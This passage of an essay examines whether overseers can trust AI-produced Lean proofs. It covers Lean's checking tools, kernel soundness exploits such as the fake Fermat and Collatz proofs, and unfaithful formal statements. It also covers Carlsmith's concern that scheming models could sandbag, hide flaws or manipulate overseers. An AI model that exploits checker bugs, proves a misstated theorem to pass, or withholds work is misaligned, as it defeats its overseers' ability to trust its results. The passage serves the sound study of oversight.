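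A machine-checked proof belongs partly to each side of this distinction. As evidence for a theorem it resembles the telescope, since people believe the theorem because every step holds, not because similar theorems have turned out to be true. But the kernel checks only the finished argument, not the search that led to it. And when a company trains a model on the kernel's results, the accepted proof is an outcome, so the argument about gaming applies. The argument about missing outcomes applies to tasks for which nobody has a theorem, but not here, because the kernel usually gives its result quickly.

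Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that outcome-based training would be hard to abandon once adopted. Designers can almost always raise a system's score by tuning all its parts together, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings that people can inspect. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system might reject such changes to itself. One reader objected that its operators would have little reason to build in that rule, because they too would face pressure to raise the score. In mathematics, the objection looks right so far, because developers now widely train models on the results of proof checkers.

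Some people favoured process supervision because they thought it made learning easier. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) weakens that argument by proving that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from supervised steps. This result doesn't address the worry about gaming, which is that the outcome measure itself is wrong. Not everyone who favours process supervision expects it to be sufficient. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes a version that also confines the AI while it is thinking and was never meant as a complete solution.

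### Evaluating the output and the process together

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could evaluate AI safety research done by AI systems. He distinguishes two ways to judge whether the output of a process has a given property. For example, a reader may want to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate. Output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to understand its claims. Process-focused evaluation means looking at the professors' reputation and the peer review. Most real evaluation mixes the two.

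Carlsmith gives a reason why it should, which is that the strength of the evidence in an output can depend on who produced it. A detective hears Bob's alibi for the night of a murder. The story is detailed and consistent, and the detective believes it partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

odds that the story is true, after hearing it = odds before × Pr[good story | true] / Pr[good story | false].

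Suppose the odds that the story is true start even, and a truthful suspect would tell such a story with probability 0.9. If an ordinary liar would manage it with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 18, and the detective should be about 95 percent sure the story is true. But if the liar is a superintelligence that would manage it with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1, and hearing the story should leave the detective's estimate at 50 percent.

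The same formula shows why someone might treat a kernel differently from an alibi. If the three premises behind checked proofs hold, the probability in the denominator is zero for every prover. If any of them fails, that probability depends on how good the prover is at finding the weakness, so the overseer is in the same position as the detective.

Another of Carlsmith's examples is a manager reviewing an employee's code. The review may catch every honest mistake but miss bugs that the employee has hidden on purpose. If the manager also has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, the review and that evidence together may be enough. Scientists often have such evidence about their colleagues, most of whom are trying to do good work. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI, and that reviewers in physics and biology have generally not faced much deliberate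 sabotage.

He suggests getting some of this evidence from experiments on how a model's behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. Researchers who can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3, can train a model on the first level and test it on the second, which gives them some idea of whether to trust it on the third. They can also try to infer the model's goals from its reasoning text or internal computation. But a scheming model, one that seeks power while pretending to cooperate, could behave well in the experiments, and a sufficiently capable one might also disguise its internal computation.

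Carlsmith says that if an overseer can't rule out scheming, strong checks on the output have to make up for the weak evidence about the process, and he counts formal methods among the strong checks. His argument therefore doesn't always favour inspecting how the AI found the proof, because an overseer who can learn little about the prover has more reason to want a sound check on the proof.

Even a perfect check covers only the work that the AI hands over. A scheming model could sandbag, which means deliberately holding back work it can do. It might supply a valid proof that one part of a security system works but not mention a flaw it had found in another part, which would leave the overseer in danger. Carlsmith also wants measures to stop such a model from manipulating people or copying itself to outside computers, since it could try either while doing good research.

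### What defenders of checked proofs can reply

Someone who holds that a checked proof is enough can accept nearly all of this without giving up the central claim. Each weakness that von Hippel and colleagues describe is a way for one of the argument's three premises to fail. An overseer can guard against these weaknesses by writing the statement separately, listing the axioms and running the exported proof through several kernels. None of these precautions requires knowing how the AI found the proof. Reading the AI's reasoning wouldn't repair an unsound kernel, and a prover that could exploit one might well be able to write misleading reasoning too.

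If the overseer learned that the AI had cheated on other tasks, they would have good reason to reread the statement and recheck the proof. But if both held up, the cheating would not count against the theorem.

Inspection also becomes less practical as the mathematics gets harder. In an addendum to his essay on asking the right question, Miranda discusses a May 2026 result in which an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. He says he doesn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. As AI-generated arguments go further beyond what people can follow, he expects informal review by experts to fall behind.

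Miranda (2026) replies in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that deciding what to ask may be the one part people cannot hand over to an AI, provided the specification is faithful. He recommends measuring whether an AI agent can write a theorem that covers everything a program is obliged to do, as the benchmark VeriBench does, and reports that agents mostly can't do this yet. This result supports his advice that people should concentrate on the statement, but it also means that a formal statement written by an AI can't be assumed to be faithful.

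The reply is convincing for an overseer who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't help one who wants a forecast for the next 30 years or wants to know what the AI will do tomorrow. For those needs, a defender of checked proofs must either show that formal statements can cover more than people expect, as Miranda believes, or accept that the overseer also needs another method.

### Where the views part

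Four questions separate these views:

1. **Can a prover fool the checker?** Both sides know that proof assistants have had soundness bugs. They disagree about whether several kernels and a tool like comparator would leave a determined prover any practical way through.
2. **Does the formal statement say what people meant?** Defenders of checked proofs expect the statement to be far easier to review than the proof. Their critics reply that a subtle mistake can make a valid proof useless, and that a statement about real machinery can become very long.
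3. **How much of what an overseer needs can anyone state as a theorem?** If the answer is nearly everything, a shortage of checkable outcomes matters much less. If it is only a small part, even a perfect checker leaves most of the overseer's work undone.
4. **What does inspecting the process add, and how far can an overseer trust it?** Inspection might reveal a misread question, withheld work or misconduct that no proof would show. A deceptive model might also have arranged what the inspector sees.

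## Whether the proof checker withstands a prover that cheats

Lean's developers designed the program mathematicians use every day for well-meaning users. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained in January 2026 that this lets everyday Lean take shortcuts for speed. He was writing in the discussion below Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026), a post on the Lean community's chat forum. He said that everyday Lean has severe weaknesses against a hostile user, that these may be impossible to fix, and that separate checkers exist to deal with them. An overseer who hears that an AI's proof passed Lean therefore has to ask which check it passed.

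### Four levels of checking

Lean's manual calls a proof attempt honest if the writer is trying to produce a valid proof, however many mistakes it contains. A malicious attempt is designed to mislead people or exploit bugs, and the manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It lists four checks, from least to most strict. Each check in this table adds to the protection of those above it.

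| Check | What it adds | What the overseer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double blue tick in the editor | Catches an unfinished proof of the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | The authors of all imported files, and every axiom in use |
| List of axioms | Catches unfinished proofs and added axioms in earlier results | The honesty of those authors |
| lean4checker | Catches errors in how Lean keeps its records, and metaprograms that add theorems without a kernel check | That the stored files are well formed and that nobody has changed what the statement means |
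| comparator | Catches a proof file that changes the statement, and protects the computer from it | Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the overseer's statement |

A metaprogram in the proof file can alter the running program that produces both the tick and the list of axioms. The tool lean4checker avoids part of this problem by reading the compiled files that Lean saved to disk and running their definitions and proofs through the kernel again. But it doesn't check whether those files have a valid structure, and an attacker can write files with an invalid structure.

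Comparator assumes that everything the prover supplies may be hostile. It works like this:

1. The overseer writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, with `sorry` where the proof would go.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks network access and limits which files the build can read or change.
3. It exports the resulting proof terms as plain data, which can't run any code.
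4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of this data, runs the proofs through the kernel and compares the proved statement with the overseer's.

The manual suggests that people need comparator only in high-risk settings, such as competitions with large prizes. That advice fits badly with the manual's classification of every unreviewed AI proof as malicious. If that classification is right and the weaker checks can't stop a determined attacker, an overseer should use at least comparator for an AI's proof. Even then, the overseer has to trust the sandbox. Böving called its permissions coarse and invited others to help narrow them.

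A proof can also use Lean to run compiled code and accept the answer without the kernel repeating the calculation. This method, called native evaluation, can be much faster, but it requires trusting Lean's compiler as well. Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check such a proof, because they don't have access to the compiler.

### Tricks outside the kernel's logic

On 4 January 2026 James Hanson posted a Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long. When he had Lean list the axioms the proof used, the list contained only one, a standard axiom. A metaprogram in the file had passed the kernel a damaged object in place of a natural number. The kernel's built-in routines for fast arithmetic gave the contradictory result that this number was neither greater than a certain bound nor less than or equal to it.

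The fake proof got past both lean4checker and SafeVerify, a community tool that, like comparator, compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement. SafeVerify reads compiled files, which can carry the damaged object unchanged. Comparator writes the proof out as text and reads it back. This turned the object into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296, and the proof failed.

Hanson thought the trick could have won bounties on Theorem Marketplace, a website that rewards people for Lean proofs. The site was using play money because its creator hadn't been confident it was robust. SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix less than six hours after Hanson's post. Böving regarded the damaged number as a minor detail. He expected someone with the right skills could craft other compiled files with a similar effect, since any tool that loads such a file lets the file's author put arbitrary data into the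 tool's memory.

In September the security company Trail of Bits described another short "proof" of Fermat's theorem, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. This one used native evaluation. A function in Lean has a logical definition, which the kernel uses, and a compiled version, which the computer runs. The two disagreed for one function, which cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece starting at an extremely large position, the definition gave the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Using both, one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove any statement.

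The editor showed blue ticks beside the theorem, but the list of axioms contained an extra entry for native evaluation, which would have warned an overseer who read the list. Trail of Bits found the fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report, and a contributor removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

An existing, stricter check rejected both fakes, which is how the levels are meant to work. Errors in the kernel are more serious for an overseer because comparator also uses the kernel.

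### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026 Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False in Rocq and in Lean's official kernel. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean. This was only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sounder, because one search had more help from experts than the other. Within four months other people had found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel too.

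Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel rejects a theorem or an ordinary definition if it mentions a variable that has not been introduced, but it had not applied this rule to one special kind of definition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, a metaprogram could exploit the gap only from inside the process that runs the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already existed. The bug did not affect comparator.

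Three days later Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar had produced his file with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers proposed a fix an hour later, according to extracts from their account that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

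The bug was in how the kernel handles inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. Some inductive types are nested inside others, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. For these, the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that. But when the surrounding type had a parameter that none of its components used, the auxiliary type omitted the parameter. The kernel therefore never checked what the writer had put there, and a carefully chosen invalid expression led to a proof of False.

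Nobody could have made this mistake in ordinary Lean, because the elaborator checks those parameters and would have rejected the file. The exploit needed a metaprogram that sent its declaration directly to the kernel. Here the elaborator was stricter than the kernel, the reverse of Lean's design. A later release closed a similar gap by making the kernel enforce another rule on inductive types that only the elaborator had enforced.

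The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that Comparator could not stop the exploit. Unlike the damaged number from January, the faulty declaration survived being written out as text, because it was made of ordinary expressions in the wrong place. The kernel outside the sandbox then read the declaration back and made the same mistake.

The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the parameter that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took a component out of a structure, nanoda did not verify which kind of structure the expression named. Kumar's file placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted where the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had appeared the week before, so the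 current version would have rejected the file.

Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the timing was instead due to the recent release of models strong enough to find such bugs. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), Brossard reports that de Moura expected more incidents like this because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844* describes the bug under its number in the public catalogue of security flaws.

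### More bugs, and some below the kernel

After the Collatz case, Lean's developers searched the kernel for related problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 changes, including the two July fixes. Two of these changes repaired bugs that could defeat comparator when it ran only the official kernel. Another four repaired known or possible soundness problems that could not defeat comparator in that setup, and the other six were mostly precautions.

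Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The developers fixed them in a release on 21 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes all three. Each requires a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to an overseer who receives proofs from an untrusted source but hardly matter to a mathematician checking their own work.

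One bug involved how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The kernel's test is designed never to report a false equality, but it can miss a true one. For example, it might find that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once A, B and C were in one group, it treated A and C as equal, although it would have given the opposite answer if it had compared them first. Treating them as equal was mathematically correct, but a prover could exploit the change of answer to make the kernel generate a rule that contradicted its own type, and could derive False from that. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has actually compared. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for this bug.

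Another bug was in how the kernel identifies proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise someone could hide the number 1 in one proof and 2 in another, then use the proofs' equality to conclude that 1 = 2. The kernel therefore has to recognize which terms are proofs. When it couldn't work out a term's type far enough to decide, it treated the term as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. A copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel needed a separate repair, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*.

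The remaining route exploited a flaw in how Lean's runtime manages memory, not a flaw in logic. The official kernel uses this runtime, as does every program written in Lean. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none are left. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an input could make this counter overflow. The runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of False.

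The August release also replaced the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions older than 6.3.0 contain bugs that can give Lean wrong results in rare cases, and some of Lean's own Linux releases had included version 6.1.2. Someone could have read all 8,000 lines of the kernel without finding this problem or the overflowing counter.

Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers fixed at least seven bugs that could let a proof of a false statement be accepted. The kernel may have had a modest number of old errors, most of which AI models have now found, in which case it is much safer than it was in June. Or stronger models may keep finding subtler errors. De Moura's remark suggests that he expects them to, but nobody yet has the data to tell.

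### What acceptance is worth

How much these bugs matter depends on how plausible the theorem was beforehand. Suppose an AI system submits proofs of surprising claims, of which only 1 in 1,000 is true. The checker accepts every proof of a true claim, but it also accepts proofs of 1 in 1,000 of the false claims. Out of a million claims, all 1,000 true ones pass, and so do 999 of the 999,000 false ones. An accepted claim therefore has a 1,000/1,999 chance of being true, or just over one half.

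This is Bayes' rule again, with the probability *a* that the checker accepts a false claim replacing the probability that a liar tells a good story. If the claim starts at even odds, as a routine lemma might, the same checker's acceptance makes it 99.9 percent likely to be true. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture starts at much lower odds, because mathematicians had tested the conjecture extensively without finding a counterexample. Anyone who heard that Lean had accepted such a disproof therefore had good reason to suspect the checker, since a soundness bug was a much less surprising explanation.

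The number *a* also depends on the prover. Suppose that each dishonest attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, independently of the others, and that the prover may try 1,000 times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the overseer sees only the successful attempt, *a* is 0.63, and a claim that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true before acceptance has only about a 0.16 percent chance afterward. If the prover already knows an exploit, *a* is 1, and acceptance is no evidence that the claim is true.

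Nobody knows the value of *a* for Lean. With honest provers it is probably far below 1 in 1,000, because the kernel bugs of 2026 needed inputs that people don't write by accident. With a capable dishonest prover it may have been close to 1 in early July, before anyone had reported those bugs. An overseer can't estimate *a* for a dishonest prover by averaging over past proofs, because most of them came from people who weren't trying to cheat.

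### A second checker

Adding a checker looks like an easy way to reduce *a*. If two checkers each accept 1 false claim in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both accept only 1 false claim in a million. An accepted claim that started at 1 in 1,000 would then be true with probability 99.9 percent, instead of one half. The calculation relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook:

Pr[both accept] = Pr[A accepts] × Pr[B accepts | A accepts].

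If the two checkers are independent, B still accepts only 1 in 1,000 of the false claims that A accepts. Suppose instead that they share some mistakes, so that B accepts 1 in 10 of those claims. Both then accept 1 false claim in 10,000, and the probability that an accepted claim is true falls to about 91 percent. If the prover can adjust its file until both checkers accept it, B will accept nearly every false claim that A accepts, and so adds almost no protection.

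The failures of 2026 include both kinds of dependence. In the bug about recognizing proofs, nanoda, which was written by different people in a different language from the official kernel, accepted the same bogus proof. Both programs relied on the same mistaken idea about how to do the test. In the Collatz case, the two bugs were unrelated, and someone combined them in a single file.

Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian, conclude from the Collatz case that independent checking still works, because the fake proof needed a separate bug in each program and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. They are right that a second kernel makes cheating harder. Nanoda also caught both exploits of the equality bug, and the memory fault didn't affect it, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. But an overseer has to keep every checker up to date, since dishonest provers can also read public bug reports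 and learn what older versions accept.

A third kernel helps only as far as it differs from the other two. Those two both had a bug in how they recognize proofs, which lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, probably doesn't have. But lean4lean did have the Collatz bug, because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel. Lean's public site for comparing kernels describes it as "not really an independent implementation". It also runs on Lean's runtime, so unlike nanoda, it isn't protected against faults in that runtime.

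On that site's tests, lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid files and accepted 143 of the 150 valid ones. The seven valid files it rejected include one on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A wrong rejection can't make anyone believe something false, but an overseer who requires every kernel to agree will sometimes have to work out which one is mistaken.

### Repairs and simpler kernels

Defenders of Lean can point to how quickly people fix it. The one-hour fix for the Collatz bug was unusually fast, but most repairs took hours or days. In the notes to its July release, the organization that develops Lean also promised to invest in more testing and independent kernels. The September release goes beyond individual repairs. When someone defines an inductive type, the kernel generates a rule for reasoning about it by induction. Earlier kernels installed this rule without checking it, but the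 new one checks that the rule agrees with its own type.

These times start when someone reports a bug, so they don't show how long a dishonest prover could have used it. The Collatz bug was also present in earlier versions of Lean 4. Late repairs are still useful because a formal proof can be checked again. Lean4lean checks all of Mathlib in about 40 minutes, so an overseer who has kept the proof files can quickly recheck old proofs after each fix. Reviewing an AI's reasoning again after learning of a new way to deceive reviewers would take far longer. However, rechecking comes too late if someone has already acted on a false theorem, for example by installing a program whose safety proof was fake.

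In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on his blog Machine Logic soon after the Collatz fake, Paulson objects that systems like Lean are designed with too much in the kernel. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and contains only a few basic rules. Its tools for defining inductive types are outside the kernel and have to build each type from those rules. If such a tool contains a mistake like the one Kumar exploited, the construction fails and no false theorem results. Paulson says he isn't writing to gloat. Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped create, has had soundness bugs too, and he allows that someone might find a monstrous one tomorrow.

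The Collatz bug supports Paulson's criticism because it was in the kind of machinery that HOL Light keeps out of its kernel. But Lean's larger kernel can work directly with inductive types and run the computations that a proof calls for, without reducing each step to basic rules. Lean also stores proof terms, which let nanoda recheck a proof. An overseer choosing between the designs has to weigh a smaller program that is easier to inspect against a larger one whose proofs other programs can recheck. Neither design would have protected against the faulty arithmetic library if every checker had used it.

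A more ambitious response is to prove that the checker is correct. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is an implementation of HOL Light whose developers have proved that it accepts only valid theorems of its logic. The proof covers the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. They must still trust the hardware, the logic and the proof assistant the developers used for the proof. Gödel's work also limits what such a system can prove about itself.

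Lean has no finished equivalent. Lean4lean's developers want to verify it in Lean but have not finished the part about inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. Even a complete proof about lean4lean's code would not rule out a fault in the runtime that executes it. Candle shows that developers can verify those lower layers too, though for a much simpler logic than Lean's.

### What the bet would test

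The $256 bet between von Hippel and Thomas is partly about whether experts will recognize a fake proof within 48 hours once comparator has accepted it. The bet stays open into 2027 unless von Hippel wins sooner.

Kumar's file could have passed comparator, and the file and Gopinathan's report came out three days apart. Von Hippel still doesn't count the file as an example of what he predicts, because anyone who reviewed it could find the cheating. Thomas can point out that the elaborator rejects the faulty declaration if someone writes it as ordinary Lean.

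But people examined the Collatz file because hardly anyone believed its conclusion. The bet also requires a proof interesting enough for experts to discuss. Most proofs an overseer would want from an AI are less interesting, such as a proof that a particular program never reads outside its own memory. A false claim of that sort could pass the same checkers by the same trick, and nobody would have a reason to spend three days investigating it.

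## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A prover can mislead an overseer without getting the kernel to accept an invalid proof, because a correct proof of the wrong statement will pass every check, including comparator's. The overseer also needs faithfulness, meaning that the formal statement matches what people meant by the informal one.

Let S again be the claim the overseer cares about and F the formal statement. A proof of F is enough if F implies S, even if the two aren't equivalent. For example, someone who wants to know whether there are infinitely many primes can rely on an AI's proof that a prime lies between *n* and 2*n* for every *n* greater than 1. The danger is that F could be true while S is false.

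### How a correct proof can miss the point

A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, and mathematicians then call it vacuous. For example, "every natural number below 0 is prime" and "no natural number below 0 is prime" are both theorems, because there are no natural numbers below 0. An impossible condition is harder to see in real files. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem involved the smallest period *N* of a sequence, and the Lean version required that no number smaller than *N* be a period. But 0 is smaller than *N*, and it counts as a period because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the condition, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

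A definition can also differ from the usual one. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by 0 gives 0. People who know these conventions can work around them, but they are easy to forget. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements begun at Google DeepMind, gives a subtler example. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 5, but the definition required an odd coefficient at every power of *x*. In Lean, every polynomial has coefficient 0 at all powers above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial qualified and any theorem about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been vacuous.

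The effect of dropping part of a statement depends on whether it was in the conclusion or the hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the cases of equality, which made the problem easier. Dropping a hypothesis has the opposite effect, because the theorem must then hold in more situations and may become false. If it does, an overseer who asked for a proof will not get one, but an overseer who asked the AI to prove or disprove a conjecture may get a valid disproof that has no bearing on the intended conjecture.

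Finally, the formal statement may be easier to prove than the one that was meant. In December 2025 Bogdan Grechuk asked Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, to formalize his proof that *y*² + *x*³*y* + *z*³ + 3 is never 0 when *x*, *y* and *z* are integers. Grechuk (2025), *Understanding output of Lean web interface*, describes the result on the Lean forum. After about 30 hours Aristotle returned a file with no `sorry` in it. Another user noticed that the theorem had two extra hypotheses, each a claim from number theory that the file didn't prove. Grechuk had seen them and was mainly asking whether the proof compiled. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that a complete proof would have to prove both claims too, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, added that a hypothesis with a harmless name could stand for 2 + 2 = 5. The two claims may well be true, but a list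 of axioms wouldn't have included them, because Lean treats a hypothesis as part of the theorem.

### Specifying a sorting routine

Programs are open to the same mistakes. Suppose an overseer asks an AI for a routine that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that the output is always in order. In Lean, the specification and a routine that satisfies it could look like this:

```lean
def Ordered : List Nat → Prop
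  | [] => True
  | [_] => True
  | a :: b :: rest => a ≤ b ∧ Ordered (b :: rest)

def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ordered (l : List Nat) :
    Ordered (emptySort l) := by
  simp [emptySort, Ordered]
```

By the definition, a list is in order if it has at most one element, or if its first element is no larger than its second and the rest is in order. The routine ignores its input and returns the empty list. Since the empty list is in order, the theorem is true and the kernel accepts it.

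The overseer might add that the output must be as long as the input. A routine that returns only zeros would still pass. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, the routine can cheat by repeating the wrong one. Here are some possible outputs for the input [2, 1, 2]:

| Output | In order | Same length | Same values | Same number of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | no | no |
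| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 2] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [2, 1, 2] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 2, 2] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The missing condition is that each value must occur as often in the output as in the input. For a routine *f*, the full specification is that for every list *l*,

*f*(*l*) is in order, and every number *a* occurs equally often in *f*(*l*) and in *l*.

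Only one output can satisfy both parts. Because the counts match, the smallest number in the input is also the smallest in the output, and the ordering puts it first. The same argument applied to the remaining numbers determines the next position, and so on to the end.

The specification now determines the answer but doesn't limit the running time. A routine could meet it by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. If the list held people's records, to be sorted by age, the specification would also have to define the order of two people of the same age.

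### How often formal statements go wrong

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems misstate theorems when they formalize them. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined three large bodies of AI-written Lean. They had produced one, called OpenMath here, from a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. The other two came from the systems M2F and RepoProver. A language model compared each Lean statement, without its proof, with the informal wording, and normally marked the pair as different if the Lean statement did not imply the informal one.

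As a second test, a language model translated each Lean statement back into English without seeing the original. A model from another company then compared the two English versions.

| Formalization | Statements compared directly | Different, direct comparison | Different, after back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

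OpenMath contained no `sorry` and no added axioms, so the usual checks would have found nothing wrong. Often the Lean version covered only part of a textbook statement. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, and the Lean version defined only one. Other theorems had extra hypotheses. One textbook result holds for square matrices of every size, but the AI had proved it only for sizes 1 to 7.

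These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the OpenMath statements. They agreed with the model on all ten that it had passed, but on only eight of the ten that it had marked as different. If the same share of its other objections were wrong, about a third of the OpenMath statements would differ from the book. The M2F figure is also limited because, for 1,834 of its 1,864 statements, the comparison used M2F's own informal description instead of the textbook's wording, so it couldn't reveal that M2F had misread the book.

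*ProofGate*, which Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, audits 635 published proofs of competition problems from two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained a `sorry`, and all passed the kernel, though 11 used native evaluation and so also relied on Lean's compiler. Yang and colleagues then used a text-similarity model to score how closely the formal statements matched the informal ones. On DeepSeek's proofs for the test half of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, 15.2 percent were scored as misaligned. That is close to the rate human experts found in earlier work, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different statements. A similarity score can also miss serious errors, because replacing one letter can change a theorem completely while barely changing the text.

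*Formal Conjectures* reports a check of 100 statements from its own collection, which found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the original. Weakened statements worry an overseer most, because an AI can prove them without proving what people wanted. The audit of AI-written textbooks suggests the risk can be much higher when an AI writes the statement and nobody reviews it.

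### Misstated Erdős problems

The problems of Paul Erdős, who posed an extraordinary number of them in his lifetime, provide the best-documented examples. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 on a website, and people have formalized hundreds of the statements. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle on many of them and reported in December 2025 that misstatements were more common than he had expected. Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, gives three examples:

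- In problem 480, someone had written *m* ≠ 0 where they meant *n* ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that used the slip.
- Problem 56 already had a real counterexample, from 1994, in which one parameter equals 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2, because the conjecture lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted.
- Problem 124 was Erdős's own rewording of an earlier conjecture. He had changed the hypotheses, apparently without noticing that this made the problem easy. Aristotle solved the new version overnight, but the earlier conjecture appeared to be still open.

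*Formal Conjectures* documents more misstated problems. Problem 1054 is whether a certain ratio *f*(*n*)/*n* grows without limit as *n* runs through the natural numbers. A misplaced parenthesis changed the question to whether the ratio itself is infinite for infinitely many *n*, which it never is. Problem 274 is about splitting a group, a set with an operation such as addition, into separate pieces. The Lean version used an existing definition of partition that required only that the pieces generate the group, not that they cover it. For example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate all the whole numbers, because 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 5.

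Sometimes the ordinary mathematical text is at fault, as the collection's maintainers say it is for problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem recognized as solved by an AI on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature.

Misstatements are likely to be more common among proved statements than among statements in general. Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements of open problems, of which 30 are easy to prove only because they are misstated. An AI might prove 27 of those 30 but only 10 of the other 970. Then 27 of its 37 proofs, or 73 percent, would be of the wrong theorem, though only 3 percent of the statements were wrong. These numbers are invented, but *Formal Conjectures* reports a similar pattern. Its maintainers regularly have AI provers attempt the whole collection, and they mostly find misstatements when they inspect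 the results.

Even after such inspection, people can disagree about what an AI has solved. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an AI prover on 353 formalized Erdős statements and resolved nine. All the proofs were correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which the proofs settled unambiguously. Problem 741, for instance, refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, roughly the share of all numbers that belong to it. That share can keep rising and falling as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The AI disproved the claim in one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, but these proofs don't establish which density Erdős meant. The claim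 for lower density remains open.

### A verified compression library

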